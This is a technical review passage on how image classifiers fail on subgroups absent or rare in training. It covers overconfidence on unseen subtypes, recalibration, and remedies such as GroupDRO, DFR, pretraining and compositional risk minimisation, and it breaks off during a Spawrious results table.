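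Li and Hoiem (2018) studied calibration on unseen subtypes in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, although later work describes the topic as unexplored. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of three tasks and tested it on groups absent from training: telling cats from dogs, tested on new breeds; recognising gender, tested on new age groups; and sorting animals into four broad classes, tested on new subclasses.

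| Task | Error rate, familiar → new | ECE, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog, new breeds | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 points |
| Gender, new ages | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 points |
| Animals, new subclasses | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 points |

When the gender classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people from age groups absent from training as about people from age groups it had seen. Su and colleagues add larger scale, more architectures, training from scratch and a comparison with corrupted images.

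Li and Hoiem point to the same problem as in the snow example, that training does not constrain $P(y \mid x)$ where $P(x) = 0$. This explains why confidence on an absent group can be wrong, but not why it is so consistently too high.

### A comparison with damaged images

Su and colleagues tested whether any network that loses 30 points of accuracy becomes this overconfident, whatever the cause. They degraded the photographs of seen subtypes using ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 image corruptions, each at five severities. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the point at which it reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, and recorded how much confidence had fallen there. The figures for corruption are averages over all the corruptions that could be matched this way.

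| ResNet-50 | Confidence lost on unseen subtypes | Confidence lost under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Living-17 | 8.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Non-living-26 | 16.2 points | 23.1 points |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Average | 9.9 points | 17.3 points |

For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on corrupted images and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. A plausible reason is that blur or noise weakens the evidence for every class, while a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal still shows fur, ears and a snout that strongly match some class, possibly the wrong one.

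Corruption and unseen groups differ in degree, since the network also became overconfident on corrupted images. On Living-17, corruption that lowered accuracy by about 32 points lowered confidence by only 19. The iNaturalist comparison uses only three corruptions, because most of the others lowered accuracy more than the unseen species did, even at their mildest. Su and colleagues also ran this comparison only on ResNet-50.

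### Why recalibration on seen groups falls short

Developers often correct overconfidence after training by temperature scaling. A network turns its class scores $z_j$ into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. If two classes have scores that differ by 3, the confidence is 95% at $T = 1$, 86% at $T = 1.65$ and 73% at $T = 3$. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

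Developers choose the temperature $T$ on held-out validation images, which here show only seen subtypes. On Living-17, temperature scaling lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 4.5 to 2.2 points on seen subtypes and from 27.6 to 19.6 on unseen ones. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, where ECE on unseen species fell from 19.3 to 8.3 points, still six times the ECE on seen species. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, transferred worse on three of the four datasets and left an ECE of 25.3 points on the unseen subtypes of Living-17. In all 20 pairings of dataset and architecture, temperature scaling narrowed the ECE gap between seen and unseen subtypes but did not remove it.

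As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues also fitted $T$ directly to the unseen subtypes, using their labels. The best values were then about 2 to 3, instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and ECE on unseen subtypes dropped to between 2 and 5 points. A single value of $T$ can therefore correct the average overconfidence on unseen subtypes. But the same value made the network underconfident on seen subtypes, where ECE rose to about 10 points. It would have to be applied only to the unseen subtypes, which requires knowing which images those are. Reweighting the validation images to resemble the unseen subtypes doesn't solve the problem either, because hardly any of those images do.

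Temperature scaling also does not fix a second problem, which is that confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones less well on unseen subtypes. Confidence scores help in deciding which predictions to check only if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones. On Living-17, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for seen subtypes and 75% of the time for unseen ones. Chance would be 50%. On ImageNet-25, the error rate among predictions above a confidence cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from about 1% on seen subtypes to about 20% on unseen ones. Part of that increase arises because the same network makes more errors on unseen subtypes, but the poorer ranking of predictions by confidence adds to it.

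Li and Hoiem had reached similar conclusions about recalibration. On their animal task, temperature scaling lowered ECE on new subclasses from 18.7 to 11.8 points. Averaging the probabilities of ten calibrated networks lowered it to 8.0, probably because networks with different starting parameters disagree more where they have no training data. They also tried raising the temperature for unfamiliar-looking images, but the validation images were all familiar, so the fit usually gave unfamiliarity no weight. The method did well when they included some new images in the fit.

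### Whether a network's scores reveal an unseen group

A score that separated unseen subtypes from seen ones could be used to flag predictions whose confidence is less reliable. Su and colleagues tried three standard scores: the confidence itself; the energy score, which combines all the class scores into one number; and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. For each, they report the probability that a random image of an unseen subtype scores as more novel than a random image of a seen one.

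For ResNet-50, confidence and energy scored about 0.7 on ImageNet-25 and BREEDS and 0.56 on iNaturalist. This is weak in practice, because at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of seen-subtype images, confidence detected only 12 to 16% of unseen-subtype images on the first two datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. The distance score did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45 to 0.47.

Su and colleagues think that a network trained only on the broad classes places all the subtypes of a class close together in its feature space, so an unseen subtype falls among the seen ones. This explanation may be incomplete, because many of the unseen images are assigned to the wrong class. An unseen type of bear whose features fall among those of dogs would also look familiar by this measure, but the network would confidently misclassify it.

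### Diversity within a class

The averages hide large differences between classes. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.7% of the seen dogs and 96.0% of the unseen ones, with an ECE of 2.2 points on the unseen dogs. For bears, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 19.3% and ECE rose to 60 points. For big cats, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, just above the 4% expected from guessing among 25 classes. The model may have labelled many of the unseen big cats as cats, which are a separate class in the task.

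Dogs have 117 seen subtypes, big cats three and bears two. Across the 25 classes, the Spearman correlation between the number of seen subtypes and overconfidence on unseen ones was −0.82. This measure compares only rankings, and −1 would mean that the network was always less overconfident on classes with more seen subtypes. The number of seen subtypes doesn't fully determine overconfidence. Vegetables and fish have 11 each, but their ECE on unseen subtypes was 27.5 and 7.0 points. Su and colleagues also tried accuracy on seen subtypes, the spread of a class's features and the margin of its confidence, but none of these added anything to the prediction.

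The correlation alone doesn't show that diversity is responsible. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of photographs, so dogs, with 117 of the 383 seen subtypes, probably make up nearly a third of the training images. A network trained on such data will tend to predict "dog" in uncertain cases, which raises its accuracy on unseen dogs and lowers it on unseen bears, even if variety among the training dogs has no effect.

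In another experiment, which addresses this objection, Su and colleagues varied the number of seen subtypes per class from one to four while keeping the number of training images per class fixed, so more subtypes meant fewer images of each.

| Seen subtypes per class | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, seen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 1.9 points | 32.5 points |
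| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 3.3 points | 32.2 points |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 4.0 points | 27.8 points |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 3.2 points | 25.8 points |

The gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 30.6 to 22.6 points, and accuracy on unseen subtypes rose by nearly 20 points with no added images. This is good evidence that diversity helps, although the range tested was narrow and most of the accuracy gain came by the third subtype.

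In the main results, ECE was always close to confidence minus accuracy. If the same holds here, average confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% with one seen subtype to about 72% with four. Accuracy rose faster than confidence as training diversity increased, so the gap between them narrowed even though the network became more confident.

### Pretrained networks and other kinds of data

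Nearly all of these networks were trained from scratch, which keeps the unseen subtypes out of training but isn't how developers usually build an image classifier. Su and colleagues ran one control on ImageNet-25 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They froze its features and trained a new last layer. The unseen subtypes were still absent from training because they lie outside those 1,000 classes.

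The gap in ECE shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy fell almost as much as before, by 28.0 points instead of 30.3, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. The distance score also became useful, rising from 0.45 to 0.75. Pretraining on a wider range of images probably accounts for most of these changes. On CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, training first on the finer labels of the seen subtypes, with no other images, changed the gap by less than 6 points and sometimes widened it.

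In this control, the contrast with corrupted images also nearly disappeared. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network lost 0.52 points of confidence on unseen subtypes and 0.56 under corruption, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 for the network trained from scratch. (The matched comparison implies about 0.6 rather than 0.76, so the two calculations must differ in some way, but the direction is the same.) The finding that confidence falls much more under corruption than on unseen subtypes, for the same loss of accuracy, may therefore apply mainly to networks trained from scratch. Pretrained networks were still overconfident, both here and in Li and Hoiem's experiments, which used a network first trained to recognise scenes.

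Unseen groups are harder to identify for vision-language models, because these models learn from very large collections of captioned images and testers rarely know which groups those collections lack. The models can classify a picture from a written prompt with no further training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 82.3% on five datasets with simple, controlled attributes, such as coloured shapes and celebrity faces, and 32.2% on three harder datasets of camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tumour slides. Both versions of CLIP scored 50.0% on the tumour slides, no better than chance.

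These two averages don't compare seen groups with unseen ones. The tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of classes, and tumour slides may be rare in the models' training data or just hard to describe in a prompt. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one set of shapes from 49.0% to 86.4%. Jeon and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models' confidence fell on the images they got wrong.

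Su and colleagues list language, tabular and vision-language models as untested for this kind of overconfidence. Kim and colleagues' simulation with TabPFN used tabular data, but its minority groups were rare rather than absent.

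## Which remedies work for which shift

On BREEDS, refitting a network's last layer recovered most of the accuracy lost on withheld subclasses, but only when the refitting used photographs of those subclasses. The best-known remedies for subpopulation shift also need examples from the affected group. They change how much each available example counts, so they can protect a rare group only if it appears in the training set. Other remedies add information from outside the training set, such as features learned from other images or an assumption about how classes and attributes combine.

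### Reweighting, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining

Group reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the factor $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ from the mixture formula. Usually $\beta_g$ is the same for every group, so all groups contribute equally to the average loss. Group resampling serves the same purpose by drawing examples from small groups more often. Wiles and colleagues draw example $i$ with probability $W_i / \sum_j W_j$, where $W_i$ is the factor for its group. Neither method works for an absent group, because it has no examples to reweight or draw.

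GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. Every group starts with the same weight $q_g$. At each step, the algorithm measures the average loss $L_g$ of each group, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and then changes the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The weights change by the rule

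$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta L_h)}.$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the loss is 2.0 for each rare group (cows on sand and camels on grass) and 0.1 for each common group. Each step then increases the weight of a rare group relative to a common one by about 1.9%. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the two rare groups together would have 87% of the total weight. In practice, their losses fall as their weight rises, which slows the change.

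The rule has little effect once a large network has memorised its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training examples perfectly. A group absent from training has no $L_g$ to measure, and giving it a large weight would not change the network.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves most of the network alone:

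1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and use the frozen layers to turn each image in a held-out set into a list of features.
3. Take equally many held-out images from each group and fit a new last layer to their features.

DFR works if the frozen features describe the bird as well as the background, and the old last layer only gave the background too much weight. The last layer has only a few thousand of the roughly 25 million weights in a ResNet-50, so a small balanced set can be enough to fit it. But features that respond mainly to snow are near zero on photographs of grass and sand. A balanced set of those photographs hardly constrains the weights on the snow features, so DFR may leave a harmful weight in place.

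### The SubpopBench results of 2023

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on their twelve datasets in the SubpopBench benchmark. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then reran the best setting three times. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models, some with attribute labels and some without.

Their main results are for training and validation data without attribute labels. Three of the algorithms can't run without them. Reweighting and GroupDRO can, but they treat each class as a group, so they correct for rare classes rather than for rare combinations of class and background. The table gives the published percentage scores for some of the methods. ReWeightCRT trains a network by ERM, then retrains the last layer with weights that balance the classes.

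| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | ImageNetBG | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 76.8 | 27.7 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 27.7 |
| Resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 77.7 | 31.4 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 31.1 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 26.3 |
| ReWeightCRT | 76.3 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 33.1 |

On CheXpert, simple class reweighting helps about as much as any other method, as one would expect when one class is rare. On Waterbirds, DFR improved on ERM by 19.9 points, while ReWeightCRT gained only 7.2.

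Both methods retrain the last layer, so the difference probably comes from the images they use. DFR uses the validation set, which in Waterbirds has each class split evenly between the two backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balances all four groups, without background labels. ReWeightCRT uses the training set, where 95% of each class is on its usual background.

CelebA supports this explanation. Its validation set comes from the official split, so it should have about the same correlation between hair colour and gender as the training set, and DFR has no such advantage there without attribute labels. The next table shows the results when Yang and colleagues supplied the labels.

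| | Waterbirds, without → with attribute labels | CelebA, without → with attribute labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 → 69.1 | 57.6 → 62.6 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 → 86.9 | 69.6 → 89.7 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 → 78.6 | 68.3 → 89.0 |
| DFR | 89.0 → 91.0 | 73.7 → 90.4 |

With attribute labels, DFR gained 16.7 points on CelebA but only 2.0 on Waterbirds. Part of the improvement comes from choosing the final model differently. In the runs with labels, the final model was the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to show the best each algorithm could do. ERM doesn't use attribute labels in training, so its 5.0-point gain on CelebA must come from this choice. The other three methods gained 17 to 21 points on CelebA, so most of their improvement probably came from using the labels in training.

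Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network benefits from balancing. They trained the feature layers and the last layer separately, using ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting for each. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets they assigned to each shift.

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
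|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The gains from balancing the last layer suggest that ERM often learns usable core features but combines them badly. However, some of the 8.1-point gain may come from correcting class imbalance, since most of the datasets with spurious correlation also have class imbalance. On MetaShift, the only dataset classified as having spurious correlation alone, the best method without attribute labels raised worst-group accuracy by just 3.0 points over ERM, from 82.1% to 85.1%. ERM was already fairly accurate there, which left less room for improvement.

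### Whether SubpopBench tested remedies for absent groups

Yang and colleagues concluded that existing algorithms had made no progress on attribute generalisation. The scores are consistent with this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because on two of the three datasets most of the algorithms had nothing they could use.

Living-17 has classes of equal size and no attribute labels, so class reweighting reduces to ERM there, as it does on ImageNetBG. On each dataset, the published scores for class reweighting and ERM are identical, including the standard deviations. Two other reweighting methods, which use gentler versions of the same weights, also have these scores. The results for all three reweighting methods therefore repeat the ERM result and don't count as further failed attempts.

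The experiment with separate layers has the same limitation. Of the three datasets with absent groups, balancing could change the sampling only on NICO++. If results on the other two did not change, an average loss of 0.4 points would mean a loss of 1.2 points on NICO++, where one photograph in a group of 50 accounts for 2 points.

Several methods scored higher than ERM on Living-17, and ReWeightCRT scored highest at 33.1%. Balancing can't be the reason, because the classes were already balanced. Resampling draws examples with equal probability on this dataset, as ERM does, yet it scored 31.4%, 3.7 points higher than ERM. Differences of that size may therefore come from chance or from the settings the search happened to pick.

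The other set of results supports the same conclusion. Living-17 has no attribute labels to supply, so the two sets differ only in how Yang and colleagues chose the final model. GroupDRO was 3.4 points better than ERM in one set and 1.0 points worse in the other. Retraining the last layer on the training data beat ERM in both, by 3.4 to 5.7 points, so it may have a small real benefit. However, its standard deviation was only 0.1, which suggests that the three runs used the same frozen features. If so, they don't show how much the result varies between trained networks.

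The Living-17 scores also appear to be average accuracies, although the summary table labels them as worst-group accuracies. In the results with attribute labels available, the summary table lists ERM at 28.2%, which is its average accuracy in the detailed table. Its accuracy on the worst class was 8.7%. ReWeightCRT had a higher average, 33.7%, but only 7.7% on its worst class. Each class has 100 test images, so the difference between the two worst-class accuracies is one image.

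An average of 28.2% is very low. Santurkar and colleagues got 58.2% on the same withheld subclasses with the same architecture, also trained from scratch, and Su and colleagues got 56.8%. Yang and colleagues mention only resizing and center-cropping the images, not the random crops and flips usually used when training from scratch, which may explain the difference. This 30-point gap between baselines is much larger than any difference between the remedies, so a method's 5-point gain on a poor network may not carry over to a better one.

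DFR scored 26.3% on Living-17, slightly below ERM. Santurkar and colleagues had successfully retrained the last layer on the same task, but they used photographs of the withheld subclasses, while DFR's validation set contains only subclasses already in training. Retraining the last layer can therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on whether the images used for retraining include the absent group.

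NICO++ is a partial exception, because its validation set includes images of the class-context pairs withheld from training. DFR's second stage can therefore use a few examples of groups absent from the first. With attribute labels, DFR still had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM (23.7% against 37.6%), and average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 75.6%. Each pair has at most 25 validation images, which may be too few to train a last layer that separates 60 classes.

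### What a group-robust method of 2026 assumes

Later methods need fewer group labels, but the training set still has to contain the groups. *ProME* proposes a method that trains the feature layers without group labels. It first trains a network in which each class has a prototype, the average of its examples' features. It then calculates a margin for each training example, which is the example's similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest prototype of another class.

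A waterbird on land should have a small margin, because its background resembles the landbirds'. The method splits the training set in half at the median margin, then continues training with a penalty that pushes the network towards features on which the same classifier works well in both halves. This is the idea behind the invariant risk minimisation of Arjovsky and colleagues, whose original version requires the data to be divided in advance.

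The second stage resembles DFR but considers several versions of the network saved during training. For each version, the method freezes the feature layers and fits a new last layer to a group-balanced validation set. It then keeps the refitted network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choosing a version before refitting could discard the one with the best features for refitting, because that version may have poor worst-group accuracy with its original last layer.

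The paper reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The earlier methods' scores come from their own publications, so differences in training may account for part of the 3.1-point gap. The paper's real datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and every group in them has training examples.

Both stages of the method depend on this. The first stage can use small margins to find exceptions to the correlation only if the training set contains some. If the correlation were perfect, splitting at the median margin would still divide the data in half, but both halves would contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The second stage needs group labels on the validation data and examples of every group it is meant to protect.

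*ProME* bounds the loss in the worse of the two halves, and extends the bound to the real groups if each group is close to one of the halves in total variation distance. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a group at distance $\rho$ from a half can have a loss at most $\rho$ higher than that half. Pictures on snow don't overlap with either half, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound allows any loss from 0 to 1.

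### Augmentation and pretraining under three shifts

Wiles and colleagues studied a wider range of interventions in 2021, training more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. Four datasets were of simple objects, one was of real tumour slides and one was of camera-trap photographs. For each dataset, they chose a class and one other attribute, and created each shift by controlling which combinations of the two appeared in the training data. They meant every combination to be equally common in the test data.

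Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. The alterations can be fixed in advance, such as random crops and colour changes, or learned from the data. For learned augmentation, the study used CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images from one set into the style of another without matched pairs. It could, for example, turn a cow on grass into a cow on sand. Domain generalisation methods instead try to remove information about the attribute from the network's features. DANN does this by training a second network to predict the attribute from the features, while the first learns features that make this difficult.

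| Shift | Most consistent improvement | Other methods that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation, with some exceptions in training | CycleGAN | Standard augmentation; pretraining on ImageNet |
| Rare attribute values | Pretraining on ImageNet | CycleGAN; standard augmentation; most domain generalisation methods |
| Unseen attribute values | Pretraining on ImageNet; standard augmentation | DANN; CycleGAN; other fixed augmentations |

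CycleGAN did best under spurious correlation, probably because a network trained on both grass and sand can learn to translate between them and produce the combinations that are rare or missing. It can't learn to produce snow without any pictures of snow. Translating cows between grass and sand may still help on snow by making a classifier rely less on backgrounds.

Pretraining and fixed augmentation can add information that the training set lacks. Random colour changes, for example, show the network colours that no training image has. But whoever chooses the augmentation has to guess correctly which changes don't alter an image's class. Colour changes were essential on two of the datasets with coloured objects and harmful on the tumour slides, where colour may help identify the tissue. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three others. Fixed augmentation also did poorly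 when the training set was small, while pretraining and CycleGAN remained useful.

Results varied widely between datasets, which the overall rankings don't show. For unseen attribute values, pretraining was best on the datasets of simple objects but not on the real-world ones. Augmentation or DANN did best on tumour slides from new hospitals, and a vision transformer or even a plain multilayer network did best on camera-trap images from new places. ImageNet photographs look little like tumour slides, so features learned from them may help less there. JTT, which upweights examples that a first network misclassified, didn't consistently beat the baseline.

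The choice of attribute also mattered. On dSprites, which shows hearts, ellipses and squares in three colours, methods differed in how well they recognised shapes in an unseen colour. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the task and asked for the colour of unseen shapes, every method was almost perfect. An absent group is a much smaller problem when nothing leads the network to use the attribute.

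### Pretraining on broader data

Yang and colleagues found that the pretraining data had a larger effect on worst-group accuracy than the architecture or the pretraining method. The table shows results for ViT-B, a vision transformer, pretrained in different ways and then trained by ERM. The first four pretraining sets contain ordinary labelled photographs, Instagram pictures with hashtags and pictures with captions. The two columns for NICO++ differ only in how the final model was chosen, because ERM doesn't use the attribute labels.

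| Pretraining data | Images | NICO++, chosen with attribute labels | NICO++, chosen without | Waterbirds, chosen with labels | CheXpert, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 20.0% | 33.3% | 51.2% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 48.0% | 50.0% | 69.9% | 47.5% |
| SWAG (hashtags) | 3.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 82.7% | 48.7% |
| LAION-2B (captions, CLIP) | 2.3 billion | 33.3% | 30.0% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
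| OpenAI's CLIP data (captions) | 400 million | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.4% | 42.2% |

On NICO++, moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K added 28.0 points in one column and 16.7 in the other, more than any algorithm gained there in the main comparison. These gains are uncertain because each NICO++ group has at most 50 test images and because the larger collections may contain the withheld combinations.

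The size of the pretraining dataset doesn't fully explain the gains. Networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, used far more images than ImageNet-21K contains but did much worse on NICO++ and Waterbirds, so the kind of supervision may also matter. The benefit also depends on the task. Switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG pretraining raised accuracy by 31.5 points on Waterbirds but only 8.3 on CheXpert's chest X-rays.

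Waterbirds has no absent groups, so broader pretraining evidently helps against spurious correlation as well. A network that already has good features for birds may rely less on the background. Su and colleagues' control gives a lower estimate of the benefit for absent subclasses, with pretraining on ImageNet-1K recovering only about 2 of the 30 points of lost accuracy. This is a cleaner test of absence than NICO++ because the pretraining labels excluded the unseen subtypes, but it didn't test pretraining on the broader collections.

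### Choosing which examples to collect

The most direct remedy for an absent group is to collect examples of it. The group is then rare rather than absent, so reweighting, GroupDRO and DFR can be used. Examples can be expensive, so it matters how many are collected from each group. Pan and colleagues study whether groups need equal numbers of examples, using a model in which one feature describes the class and another the attribute. Each feature follows a bell curve centred at a positive or negative value, depending on the class or attribute.

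Let $m_1$ measure how easily the first feature separates the two classes, and $m_2$ how easily the second separates the two attribute values. The classifier adds the features together with weights, and $\tau$ is the weight on the attribute relative to the class feature. If both classes are equally common and equally correlated with the attribute, the accuracy on a group is

$$\text{Acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right).$$

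$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The plus sign applies to groups that follow the correlation, such as cows on grass, and the minus sign to the exceptions. With balanced groups, the best classifier ignores the attribute, so $\tau$ is 0. As the correlation strengthens, $\tau$ rises because using the attribute improves accuracy on the training data.

Pan and colleagues set $m_1 = m_2 = 2$. Solving the model with these values gives the following accuracies for a classifier that is optimal on unlimited training data.

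| Share of each class on its usual background | Groups that follow the correlation | Exceptions | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 93.4% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |

Moderate imbalance lowers average accuracy very little. On the same average, called adjusted accuracy, balanced data reached 92.1%. In a grid of 49³ training mixtures, including ones with unequal classes, the best tenth all reached at least 91.8%. A developer who can't collect perfectly balanced data may therefore lose almost no accuracy.

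Average accuracy slightly understates the loss for the worst group. Going from 50% to 60% in the table lowers the average by 0.1 points but lowers accuracy on exceptions by 1.5 points, because gains in the common groups offset most of the loss in the rare ones.

The same formula can guide data collection. Pan and colleagues describe a training mixture by three numbers: the share of one class, and the share of each class that has its usual attribute value. They differentiate adjusted accuracy with respect to each number to find the change in the mixture that improves accuracy fastest. In the symmetric cases in the table, that change is to add exceptions until the groups are balanced. In many asymmetric mixtures, the calculated direction differs from the direction towards balance. They report that following the calculated direction improved results more efficiently for some mixtures of real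 images and text, and suggest also using it to set targets for resampling and last-layer retraining.

The last two rows of the table show how much the first exceptions help in this model. With 1% exceptions, ordinary training raises accuracy on those groups by only a few points, but reweighting could restore all of them to 92.1%, given unlimited data. The model gives an accuracy for the absent groups even without exceptions, because it assumes that the class and attribute features behave the same way in every combination. It doesn't cover a third background, such as snow, for which a developer would have to know how the features change.

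For unseen attribute values, the number of different values in training may matter more than the balance between them. Su and colleagues varied the number of subtypes per class from one to four while keeping the number of training images fixed, so their experiment is some of the best evidence for any remedy that doesn't involve collecting data from the absent group.

### Building a missing combination from its parts

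Sometimes a developer can't collect examples of an absent group, but has other examples of its class and of its attribute value. If camels on grass are missing, a crude option is to train only on pictures with sand, where both animals occur. This removes the correlation between animal and background, but it also discards every picture of grass, so grass becomes a background that is absent from training.

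Compositional risk minimisation, which Mahajan and colleagues built on their additive energies, keeps the grass pictures. It first trains a network to predict the class and the background together, with an energy $E_1(x, y)$ for each class and an energy $E_2(x, a)$ for each background. Adding the camel and grass energies gives a score for a camel on grass.

The remaining unknown is the constant $Z$ for camels on grass. Without it, the energies can't be compared fairly with those of the other groups. The second stage estimates it from the training images:

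$$Z(\text{camel}, \text{grass}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{train}}}\left[\frac{\exp(-E_1(x, \text{camel}) - E_2(x, \text{grass}))}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\right].$$

The denominator is the density of the training data, which the first stage supplies as a mixture of the three fitted groups. Only the ratio matters, so an error that multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor cancels. The method then sets the group proportions to those expected at test time, such as a quarter each, and adds the probabilities of the two camel groups to get the probability of "camel".

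This method can handle a group with no training examples, but only if every training example has an attribute label and the developer knows which combinations to expect. Estimating $Z$ also requires training images that at least slightly resemble camels on grass. If very few do, they dominate the average and make the estimate unstable.

GroupDRO and DFR need examples of camels on grass, while compositional risk minimisation needs the additive assumption to hold for that group. When it holds, one missing combination can do less damage than a rare group does under ERM. Compositional risk minimisation still cannot handle snow or perfect correlation, because both leave groups outside the discrete affine hull.

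## What happens when both shifts are present

When an attribute correlates perfectly with the class, a classifier can learn to rely on the attribute, and the training data contain no examples that would correct it. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of realistic images that comes close to this case. The task is to distinguish four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi), and the attribute is which of six backgrounds appears in the image.

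Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated the pictures from prompts with slots for breed, fur, pose, place and time of day. It sometimes left the dog out, so a captioning model was run on each picture, and only those whose captions contained the right keywords were kept. The full collection has 152,064 images.

### One background for each breed

In the one-to-one task, each breed has its own background in training, and all four breeds share a fifth. The easy version looks like this:

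| Breed | Own background in training | Shared background in training | Background in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Beach | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Beach | Jungle |

The training data come in two environments, and each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one and 87% in the other. Lynch and colleagues included this difference so that methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) could detect that the background is unreliable. If the environments are equally large, a classifier that uses only the background is right on about 94% of the training images. It is wrong on every test image, because each test dog appears on another breed's background.

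The beach pictures mean the correlation is not strictly perfect, but they are of limited use for reweighting. Giving all eight training pairs of breed and background equal weight would raise the beach pictures from 8% of the total to half. Reweighting can't add weight to bulldogs on dirt, because the training set has none. A classifier could also use the dog's shape on the beach and the background everywhere else. It would fit every training image whatever the weights, and still misclassify every test image. The beach pictures help only indirectly, by making the network learn features that distinguish the breeds.

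They would help more under the additive assumption of compositional risk minimisation. Training images link bulldogs to beaches, beaches to labradors, and labradors to dirt, so bulldogs on dirt lie in the discrete affine hull of the training groups. The one exception in the medium version is the corgis, which stand in snow at test time. None of that version's training images show snow, so the split has both missing combinations and an unseen attribute value.

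### Two breeds, two backgrounds

The many-to-many task ties pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in the jungle during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on snow or on the beach. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

The two pairs of breeds share no background in training, so the grouping of breeds and the grouping of backgrounds are perfectly correlated. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds. A classifier that uses the background to pick the pair and the dog's shape to choose within it gets every training image right and every test image wrong. If the environments are equally large, all eight training groups are the same size, so balancing them has no effect on training. No chain of training groups connects a bulldog to snow, so the test groups are outside the hull.

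Lynch and colleagues compared six methods, all starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the test accuracy of five of them with a ResNet-50. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's features, and CausIRL does something similar with another distance measure.

| | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
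|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
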